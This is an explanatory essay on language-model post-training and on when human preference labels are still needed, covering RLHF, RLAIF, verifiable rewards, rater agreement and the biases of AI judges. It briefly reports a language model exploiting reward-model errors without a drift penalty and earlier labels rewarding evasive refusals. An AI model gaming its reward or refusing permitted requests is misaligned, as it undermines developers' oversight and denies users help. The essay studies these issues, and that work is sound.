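# Which judgements in language-model training still need human preference labels

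## Where a language model's training signal comes from

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then continued with executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar facts. Post-training is the set of later stages that turn such a model into an assistant.

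Post-training needs a signal, which is a record or rule that marks certain answers as worth producing. The signal can come from written example answers, from people's choices between answers, from another model's choices, or from a program that checks the answer. The request "Write a condolence note to a colleague whose father has died, in under 60 words" can illustrate how each of these works, using two candidate notes. In note A, the writer expresses sorrow and offers to cover the colleague's meetings that week. In note B, the writer is more formal and assures the colleague that his father is at peace.

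### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes in requests paired with good answers. Someone writes a condolence note, and the training procedure goes through it token by token. At each position the model computes the probability of the token that the author in fact wrote, and the procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to raise that probability. In symbols, for a request x and a written answer y, it minimises

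$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and returns a model that writes in the manner of its examples. Nothing in the formula refers to a worse note, so the model gets no information about what to avoid.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, also notes that good example answers are expensive to collect, and that a fixed set of them does not adapt when users' preferences or the developer's criteria change. It adds that safety, politeness, tone and creativity are hard to express as a single correct answer. For example, many different condolence notes would be suitable, and a person who could not write a good one may still see at once which of two is better.

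### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from that ability to compare. Raters see the request with notes A and B and record which they prefer, and each such record is a preference label. Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that returns a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

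$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two notes. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as r_A − r_B grows.

Suppose four raters compare the notes and three prefer A. Let d be the gap r_A − r_B and P the probability that the formula assigns to choosing A. Training adjusts d to make the observed choices as likely as possible, which means maximising 3 log P + log(1 − P). The maximum is at P = 3/4. Setting 1/(1 + e^(−d)) equal to 3/4 gives e^(−d) = 1/3, so d = ln 3, or about 1.10.

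Only the gap has any meaning. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the four labels exactly as well as scores of 101.10 and 100, and for this reason Liu and colleagues advise reading a reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it induces. The formula also has no place for the reason behind the odd vote out. The fourth rater may have clicked carelessly, or may be religious and have found note B the more comforting, and the fitted gap is 1.10 either way. (Had all four chosen A, the best-fitting gap for this pair alone would be infinite. A real reward model avoids that in part because it fits one set of weights to many thousands of pairs.)

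Those shared weights also let the reward model score notes that no rater has seen, as the last stage requires. In that stage, the language model writes many notes, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to write more like the notes that scored well. Developers subtract a penalty from the score. This penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as the language model's output drifts from that of the model they started with. Without the penalty, the language model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model, which at best approximates what people want.

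Christiano and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human preferences in 2017 to train agents on Atari games, with people choosing between recorded clips of play. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made the sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward model and reinforcement learning standard, and ChatGPT made it widely known. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used about 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. Tülu 3, an open model that he and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in late 2024, used about a million examples, most of them machine-written, then about a million preference pairs, and finally about 10,000 prompts whose answers were checked automatically.

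### Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human rater. Anthropic introduced the term with Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles. The AI judge receives the request, the two notes and one or more of the principles, and returns "A" or "B". For the condolence note, a principle might be "Choose the answer that would be easier for a grieving person to read." Early versions compared the probabilities the judge assigned to the tokens "A" and "B", but current judges more often write out some reasoning first.

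The labels can go into the same Bradley-Terry fit, and the resulting reward model can drive the same training loop. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) separately lists a variant called direct RLAIF, which skips the reward model and passes the judge's score straight to the training algorithm. In both versions, nobody reads notes A and B, but people still influence the result because they wrote the principles and much of the text the judge was trained on.

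### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checking function. The function scores each answer to a request, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the algorithm shifts the model towards answers that pass. RLVR is best suited to mathematics and programming. Lambert gives the example of finding the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the model's working and compares it with 77. For a programming task, the checker runs the model's code against tests, so it can accept many correct solutions.

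A program can check part of a condolence note to a colleague by counting the words and confirming that his name appears. But a 40-word note telling him to cheer up would pass both checks. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, credits RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) with eliminating the subjectivity of human preferences and the cost of collecting them. That is true for the word count but not for the note as a whole, because the checks don't measure whether it consoles him. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, verifiable rewards are hard to game when the thing checked is the same as the thing wanted.

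Training with verifiers also overlaps with RLAIF. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) points out that some verifiers are themselves models, such as one that decides whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. Developers can split a quality such as tact into a rubric, a written list of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one.

### Measuring how far raters agree

Half the time, four raters who each tossed a coin would split three to one, so the reward gap of 1.10 implied by such a split may not reflect a real difference between the two notes. We need to know how much the raters agree beyond chance before we can judge how useful a set of preference labels is, or whether an AI judge reproduces it.

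Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Suppose two raters each compare 100 pairs of condolence notes, and one note in each pair is longer than the other.

| | Rater 2 prefers the longer | Rater 2 prefers the shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 prefers the longer | 67 | 13 |
| Rater 1 prefers the shorter | 13 | 7 |

They agree on 67 + 7 = 74 pairs, which sounds respectable. But each of them picked the longer note 80 times in 100. Two raters with that habit who never read the notes would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters filled:

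$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.74 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.19$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Kappa depends on how one codes the labels. Preference datasets usually record "first answer" or "second answer", and if the order on screen is random, each rater will pick the first about half the time. Expected agreement is then 50%, and the same 200 judgements give a kappa of (0.74 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.48. Both figures are valid, but the higher one counts a shared preference for long notes as agreement, while the lower one excludes it. The better choice depends on whether length is part of what makes a note good or a bias the raters share.

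Cohen's kappa covers two raters who label the same items. Large labelling projects have many raters, each of whom sees a small part of the data, and for these the usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were pooled and reassigned at random. In the table, D_o is 0.26. The pool holds 160 "longer" labels and 40 "shorter" ones, so D_e is 2 × 160 × 40 / (200 × 199), about 0.32, and alpha is 0.19 as well. Alpha can be calculated when some labels are missing, and on a graded scale it can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. The second feature is useful because some labelling projects ask how strongly a rater prefers an answer. Early work on Anthropic's Claude, for example, used an eight-point scale.

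The shared signal in people's judgements is the part on which they agree more than chance would predict. If this agreement is low, the labels contain little shared signal. The cause could be careless raters, vague instructions or real disagreement.

### The claim that only subjective judgements need people

One way to divide the work among the four sources of signal is to have programs check what has a right answer and people label the rest. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes RLVR as complementing RLHF because no absolute verifier exists for subjective tasks such as creative writing or conversational etiquette. In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as when they ask which poem is better or which tone is kinder. The strong form of the claim is that developers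 can now confine human preference labels to irreducibly subjective categories. These are judgements whose correctness is a matter of how people respond or what they value, so no outside fact or complete written standard can replace asking them. Tone, humour and safety are the usual examples.

A subjective judgement does not necessarily require human labels just because no verifier can check it. An AI judge might predict people's reactions well enough, and early RLAIF research reported that it could on chat tasks. Developers can also train a model on people's reactions without commissioning labels. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes training a preference model on pairs drawn from a community's ordinary behaviour, to predict which item in each pair would get the stronger reception.

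The second claim is that judgements with a right answer no longer require people. Lambert disputes this for the hardest material. He says machine-written data has largely replaced human-written data in SFT, but people remain essential at the limits of what models can do and for establishing the ground truth used to test them. People are not necessarily the better labellers of such material, however. Ai2's *Hybrid Preferences* warns that raters make mistakes on complex examples and on content beyond their expertise, and proposes sending some comparisons to people and others to a model. Lambert reports in *Lecture 7* that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The exact mix of human and AI labels in their latest models is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how far they have restricted human labels to particular kinds of judgement.

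Cost is the most obvious reason to care where preference labels come from. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human label at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and the price of one from a capable model at less than a cent. At those rates, a million comparisons cost between $1 million and $10 million from people and under $10,000 from an AI judge. Human labelling is also slow and wasteful. Lambert's book chapter *Preference Data* describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, with delivery spread over about six weeks and much of the early batches likely to be discarded.

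Human and AI labels are more evenly matched on quality. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Adding more raters averages out the noise. But an AI judge biased toward formal condolence notes will keep favouring note B, and collecting more labels from it only makes the error look better supported. "Low bias" is somewhat generous to human raters, though, since they also reward length and flattery, and reward models learn those habits from them.

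The source of the labels also affects whose judgement the model learns. Lambert points out that a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and taste into one number, which also reflects the raters' psychology and culture and the design of the screen in front of them. Professional workforces produce the labels for the most popular models, under instructions that outsiders normally never see. If few of those raters are religious, the trained model may seldom write a note like B, even though no one decided that it should not. With an AI judge, the decision about what to favour passes to whoever wrote the principles and trained the judge. Developers can publish written principles, but publication does not show whether the finished model follows them, and Lambert describes the link from training data to behaviour as still largely unaudited.

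## What makes a judgement subjective, and when that requires people

Whether a condolence note consoles its recipient is subjective because the answer depends on how people respond, and it would still be subjective if every rater agreed. Raters can also disagree about something objective, such as whether the note has fewer than 60 words, if they are tired and miscount. Disagreement is therefore a poor sign of subjectivity, although people often cite it as one. It can come from error, from a request that leaves out something important, or from differing tastes and values, and each cause needs a different remedy.

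### Error, missing context and taste

The simplest way to find errors is to ask the same people again. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and gave a reason for each label. They later reviewed their own reasons and one another's. The 500 items had an average of 1.50 different labels each, counting only labels that the annotators who gave them still accepted, and 1.28 counting only labels that other annotators accepted. Rechecking exposed some mistakes, but people still disagreed about what a sentence implies, which few would call a matter of taste.

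Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose distinguishing hard questions from differing standards by looking at which raters accept each other's reasoning. If certain items cause trouble whoever judges them, the raters are probably looking for the same answer and finding it hard to reach. If the same raters keep siding with each other across many items, they probably hold different standards from the other raters.

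Some labels do not reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for raters who had scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a dataset of ratings from people in 75 countries. In 20% of 683 such cases, the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater scored identical replies to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. In a second dataset, of harm ratings, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Nobody has yet shown that removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

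Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers may be easier than rating abstract qualities. They also point out that repeated questions don't reveal when raters interpret the same word differently. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who always takes it to mean comforting will each answer consistently. These raters may disagree about notes A and B without differing in taste, and clearer instructions would resolve the disagreement.

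Many requests also leave out what a rater would need to know. "Is coffee good for you?" has a different best answer for someone with high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 requests from five evaluation datasets, and it labelled 76% as open-ended and 18% as missing essential information. They then added invented details about the user to a sample of underspecified requests and asked three people to judge each pair of answers. They measured agreement as the share of votes that matched the majority, which would be 63% if three people chose at random between the first answer, the second and a tie. When both the models and the raters saw the added details, agreement rose from 66–71% to 74–76%, depending on which models had written the answers. Only one of the three increases was statistically significant. The context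 probably helped, but the raters still disagreed often.

Two conflicting answers can both be correct when a question leaves out a detail. Malaysia became independent in 1957 if one means the Federation of Malaya, and in 1963 if one means the larger state that Malaya formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that training towards a single preferred answer discards others that are equally acceptable. They recruited 20 Malaysians, and for each of 107 prompts, three of them accepted or rejected each of three answers. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority.

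That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting that share at random would have given the same result on about 80% of prompts. The study does show that people often accept several answers when the format lets them. Forcing a choice between two acceptable answers can therefore split annotators even when none of them has a strong preference.

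### The Diverging Preferences study

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why raters disagree in two datasets that developers use to train reward models. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four raters compared each pair and could call one answer significantly better, slightly better or tied with the other. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers treated the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers restored those pairs.

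A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters significantly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. A version of Cohen's kappa that gives more weight to larger disagreements was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, which indicates some agreement beyond chance in both datasets, but not a great deal.

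The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
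| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of limited capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified requests influenced over 75% of disagreements. Length was the most common cause in both datasets. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error.

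The evidence for that conclusion is good but incomplete. The last row of the table covers mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, which one rater may catch and another miss, but no category covers a rater's careless click. The researchers also assigned the causes themselves, and because almost any two answers differ in length, a plausible reason for a split is easy to find. When three of them independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappas were only 0.59 and 0.58. The study makes a strong case that disagreement has recognisable causes, but it does not show how many of these raters would have made the same choice a week later.

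### What a single score hides

If two raters strongly prefer note A and two strongly prefer note B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of zero. The gap is also zero if four raters have no preference and happen to split evenly. A developer who looks only at the scores therefore can't tell interchangeable notes from notes that sharply divide people.

Developers commonly lose even more information by reducing several votes to one majority label before training. A 3–1 vote then becomes a win for A, just as a unanimous vote would. Training on that label alone pushes the gap past 1.10, the value that fits all four votes, and upwards without limit.

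Training on the vote shares avoids this false certainty. But Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the formula can then represent disagreement only by shrinking the score gap. A mild preference that everyone shares can get the same gap as a strong preference that a minority firmly rejects.

Votes also leave out how much each person cares. According to *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), when raters differ in ways the training data doesn't record, standard training behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by adding up how many others each voter ranks below it. In one of the paper's examples, low-income students are a minority but care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, US government grants for such students, and standard training gives their preference too little weight.

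Zhang and colleagues found that trained models obscure disagreement between raters. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted helpfulness scores put the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged and 1.34 when they were sharply divided. An AI judge was no better at recognising disagreement. On MultiPref, it chose a winner for 74% of pairs on which raters diverged and 73% of pairs on which they agreed.

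Such a judge can also penalise a model for responding sensibly to a vague request. The researchers looked at divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. For six of the underspecified prompts, a model asked the user for clarification, and that response lost five times. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is worrying if the user needed a clarifying question.

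### Reward models that predict a spread

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version by Zhang and colleagues gives each answer a mean score and a standard deviation, and the difference between two answers' scores follows a normal curve. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the curve so that the predicted share of each label matches the share among raters.

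Two pairs of notes can have equal mean scores within each pair but differ in how much raters disagree. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.25, the model predicts that about 95% of raters will call a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts that about 20% will call a tie, about 23% will significantly prefer the first note, and another 23% will significantly prefer the second. A standard reward model would return a gap of zero for both pairs.

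The researchers tested this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agree. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For standard reward models, they treated a small score gap as a sign of disagreement, which gave AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.49. The model with means and standard deviations reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. The best gain over a comparable standard model was about 0.16 on each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy in predicting which answer people preferred. An AUROC of 0.62 still means ranking the two pairs wrongly nearly four times in ten, which may be good enough to flag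 pairs for a second look but not to replace asking several people.

These models also need more than a record of who won. Fang and colleagues show that such data cannot determine the means or the standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves the predicted choices unchanged. They solve this by adding two absolute judgements, such as whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose "acceptable" is at 0 on the scale and "good" is at 2. If 84% of people would call a note acceptable and 16% would call it good, the matching normal curve has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 4.

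They derived the extra labels from other reward models and AI judges, and report better results on four datasets with split votes. This is a cheap way to fix the scale, but one judge's score doesn't show how people differ.

A normal curve may also be the wrong shape for human scores. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that scores in the HelpSteer2 disagreement data often form clusters or opposing camps, which a curve with one peak cannot describe. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set of reward functions that together account for conflicting choices, without sorting raters into groups beforehand.

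### Why disagreement alone does not call for human labels

Developers do not need to keep buying human labels wherever raters disagree. If raters misread the task, more labels from them will not make it clearer. If the request lacks context, the model can ask the user for it. Even real differences in taste may not need new labels. Length is the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' data, and a developer could let users choose short or long answers. If tastes follow a stable pattern, a model trained on old labels may predict them well enough.

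A judgement can still require people when raters agree on it. Raters might all reject a condolence note that tells a grieving colleague to cheer up, but the note is still bad because of their reaction. An AI judge that rejects the note is predicting that reaction, and someone has to check that the prediction is correct.

Sometimes there is no settled preference to predict. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes sorting verified human labels into objective and potentially controversial ones. Even with a structured procedure, some preferences remained ill-defined because of subtle differences in tone and varying expectations about safety. More votes on such a case may only measure the confusion more precisely, so somebody has to decide what the model should do.

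Making that decision is one of three jobs people do in training. They set the target by deciding what counts as a good answer and whose reactions matter. They label training data by judging particular answers against the target. They audit the result by checking whether the finished model, or an AI judge used during training, meets the target.

InstructGPT shows how setting a target differs from labelling. OpenAI gave its raters pages of instructions on how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and the raters applied them to tens of thousands of prompts. Lambert calls such guidance the specification that shapes the labels. An AI judge might now do much of the ranking, but people would still have to decide what the instructions should say.

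Auditing takes far fewer labels than training. A random sample of 400 comparisons is enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often an AI judge matches people's choices. Those labels must come from people, because a second AI judge may share the first one's bias. The claim that developers need human labels only for subjective categories is therefore most plausible when it covers labelling training data and excludes audits.

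### Five questions to ask about a judgement

Five questions can help decide which of these jobs need people. They are drawn from the evidence above, and nobody has validated them as a formal test.

1. *Is there an outside check?* If a calculation, an experiment or a later event settles the matter, it should outrank raters' opinions. People may still label some cases when the check is slow or expensive. No such check exists for whether a note is consoling, apart from how people react to it.

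2. *Can someone write the standard down completely?* If so, a person or a model can apply it without preference labels, and the human work lies in writing it. One way to find out is to give the written standard to several careful raters. If they still split, either the wording is unclear or the standard leaves something to taste.

3. *Does an AI judge reproduce the shared signal?* It should match what people have in common about as well as another rater would, and researchers have statistical tests for that comparison. Where people split sharply, the judge should also predict the split, which naming the majority's favourite does not do. If it passes, people can move from labelling to auditing. If raters barely agree beyond chance, there is little signal for a judge to reproduce, and a good match with the recorded labels proves little.

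4. *Does the target differ between groups or change over time?* Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians on special privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and other indigenous groups. Overall, 49% supported the privileges and 48% favoured equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported them, while 65% of East Malaysian respondents favoured equal treatment. A judge that learned from one group could fail badly for the other. Preferences can also drift during and after labelling, as Lambert notes. Either problem is a reason to collect new labels from the people concerned and to record which group each label came from.

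5. *Does the decision need the consent of those affected?* A perfect prediction of how every Malaysian would vote on those privileges would not settle the matter, because people have a claim to take part in the decision. Combining their preferences is itself a moral choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes conditions under which the best single policy is the one that maximises average reward across types of people, and an average can let large gains for some outweigh losses for others. Paid raters cannot give consent on everyone's behalf either. Decisions of this kind call for consultation, a vote or some other way for those affected to object, and this should happen while the target is still open to change.

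## How far AI judges can stand in for human raters

Whether people can move from labelling to auditing depends on how well an AI judge performs, which depends partly on the procedure used to run it. For example, a model comparing two notes may choose differently when their order is reversed.

### From two answers to a training signal

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt for the AI judge with up to four parts. The first part gives instructions, which can simply ask which answer is better or resemble the detailed guidance that human raters receive. A developer with written principles would include one in these instructions. A few worked examples may follow. The prompt then gives the request and the two answers, and ends with words such as "Preferred Response=", so that the next token should be "1" or "2".

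A program reads the probabilities that the judge assigns to those two tokens and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose note A comes first and gets 80%. The program then swaps the notes and runs the judge again, and A gets 60%. The average, 70%, is a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that A won.

The judge can also write out its reasoning, which the program adds to the prompt before asking the judge to choose. With simple instructions, this raised the judge's agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. The judge's size affected agreement far more than the prompt did. The largest model that Lee and colleagues tested agreed with people on 78.0% of summaries, and the smallest on 62.7%.

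A reward model can learn from a judge's soft labels in the same way as from human vote shares, so a label of 70% gives a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But the judge's label is one model's confidence, whereas a 70% vote share for note A is evidence of how people differ. The judge can be 70% confident about a pair on which every human rater would agree.

In direct RLAIF, which skips the reward model, the judge scores each note from 1 to 10 during training. The program averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. If the judge puts 20% on a score of 6, 50% on 7 and 30% on 8, the result is 7.1, or about 0.36 after rescaling to run from −1 to 1. Direct scoring avoids a problem with reward models, which are trained on notes that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning began. They become less reliable as training goes on because the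 notes they have to score look less and less like those earlier ones. However, direct scoring requires a call to the judge for every note.

### Constitutional AI and the labels that stayed human

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a harmless assistant without asking anyone which answers were harmful. They started with a model that Anthropic had already trained to be helpful using human preference labels. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then asked it to criticise each answer against a written principle and rewrite it. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the first answer recommended an app. The revised answer called this an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train a new model on four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, along with ordinary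 helpful answers.

The next stage introduced AI preference labels. An AI judge compared two answers to each harmful prompt under one of 16 principles, picked at random for each pair. One principle asked for the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. This produced 182,831 labels for harmlessness. The researchers then trained one reward model on these labels and 135,296 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful answer.

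People supplied about 43% of the training comparisons, including all of those for helpfulness. They also wrote the principles and 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and crowdworkers made over 18,000 comparisons to test the trained models. The method replaced people only in labelling training data for harmlessness.

At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers judged models trained on AI harmlessness labels less harmful than models trained on human ones. But the two sets of labels followed different instructions. Anthropic's earlier raters had chosen the less harmful answer, which rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to favour an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless one that dodged the question, while the human labels used in training still reflected the earlier instructions. Changing the target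 by editing a few sentences is a real advantage of AI labelling, but this comparison doesn't show that the AI judge was better than human raters would have been with the new instructions.

The AI labels also had side effects. When the researchers trained a model on them for too long, it began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its explanation usually named a winner, which pushed the probability of that answer close to 100%. Models trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers got better results by forcing every label into the range from 40% to 60%, which limits the target reward gap for any single pair to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In both cases, people had to look at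 the model's output to discover the problem.

### Comparing RLAIF with RLHF

Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with human labels under otherwise equal conditions, which Constitutional AI had not done. They used two versions of PaLM 2, a family of models that Google released in 2023. The large version supplied the AI labels. They trained one copy of the extra-small version on those labels and another on the original human labels, then asked people to evaluate the results, collecting three ratings for each of about 2,000 items.

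The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation and holding a harmless one. Raters ranked answers from the different models on the first two tasks and marked each answer as harmless or harmful on the third. The adjusted figures estimate what the result would have been if the answers had been equally long.

| Result | RLAIF | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% |
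| Adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful conversation: preferred to the SFT model's answers | 63% | 64% |
| Adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless conversation: answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |
| Adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

In direct comparisons, raters chose the RLAIF model over the RLHF model 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful conversation, neither of which differs significantly from an even split. RLAIF's lead on harmlessness was statistically significant. The SFT model's harmless rate was 64%.

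When the smallest judge, the extra-small PaLM 2, labelled summaries to train a model of its own size, raters preferred the trained model to the SFT model 68% of the time. Direct scoring by the same judge raised that to 74%. Lee and colleagues tried one way of adding AI labels to human ones, and it did not help. A model trained on both beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant.

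The PaLM 2 judges in this study were useful even though Google had trained them to follow instructions without reinforcement learning, so a judge does not need to go through RLHF first. This matters because developers put most chat models through RLHF, and the labels those models give may indirectly reflect human labels. That concern applies to one of the judges in *Constitutional AI*, which reasoned before choosing and had gone through RLHF for helpfulness. The PaLM 2 judges had still learned from a great deal of human writing, so the result does not show that a model can judge answers without any human influence.

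The narrow range of tasks is a more serious limitation; none of them isolates humour or warmth, for instance. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither human nor AI labels meaningfully improved on SFT after the researchers corrected for length. A tie between human and AI labels is informative only on tasks where preference labels help.

Average win rates can also hide large differences between types of request. Suppose a fifth of the requests ask for jokes. If raters prefer the RLHF model's jokes 70% of the time and its other answers 45%, its overall win rate is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 50%. The methods would appear equal even though human labels were clearly better for jokes. Raters also had to rank the answers without ties, so any pairs they could not tell apart would have pulled the result towards 50%.

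The reward models were less evenly matched than the finished models. Lee and colleagues tested them on human choices held back from training. For helpful conversation, the reward model trained on human labels predicted 76.0% of those choices, and the one trained on AI labels predicted 67.8%. The gap was about five points for summaries and two for harmlessness. The reward model trained on human labels had an advantage because its training labels came from the same source as the test. Even so, the AI labels missed something in the human choices. Either it mattered little to the finished models, or their evaluation was too coarse to detect it.

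The large judge agreed with human raters on 78% of summary pairs, while an earlier estimate put agreement between human raters at 73–77% on such pairs. This comparison may favour the judge, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident, and those are probably easier. Lee and colleagues recommend that trained human experts remain the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

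### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Lee and colleagues measured it by swapping the order of two summaries and counting how often the judge chose the same position both times. The large PaLM 2 did so for 18% of pairs, the small version for 21% and the extra-small version for 56%. In these cases, the large model nearly always chose the first summary, while the smaller two nearly always chose the second. These figures describe models from 2023, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) still lists position bias among the most extensively studied faults of AI judges.

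Averaging a judge's preferences over both orders cancels its position bias but doesn't make it better at comparing the notes. If a judge always gives 90% to whichever note comes first, note A gets 90% in one order and 10% in the other. The averaged soft label is 50%, which favours neither note but contains no information about them.

Length is harder to deal with because it can be part of quality. A summary may be longer because it covers more of the post, or because it repeats itself. A measurement in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) suggests that AI judges are worse than people at telling these cases apart. The judges' ratings of how verbose a model's answers were had a correlation of 0.87 with the raw length of the answers, compared with 0.44 for human raters. In a linear fit, length would account for about 76% of the variation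 in the judges' ratings and 19% in the human ratings.

That result concerns ratings of verbosity, not how often a judge prefers the longer answer. But a developer who asks a judge whether a condolence note is wordy may get an answer based on little more than its word count. Human raters also show length bias. In the Lee study, the RLAIF model's summaries averaged 164 characters and the SFT model's 132, and adjusting for length removed more than half of the margin by which the RLAIF model's win rate exceeded 50%.

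Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over those of other models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this bias is hard to measure because a judge's own answers may really be better. Human labels can help to separate bias from a real difference in quality. If a judge picks its own condolence notes over another model's 70% of the time, and people who don't know which model wrote each note pick the judge's 60% of the time, only the ten-point difference is evidence of bias.

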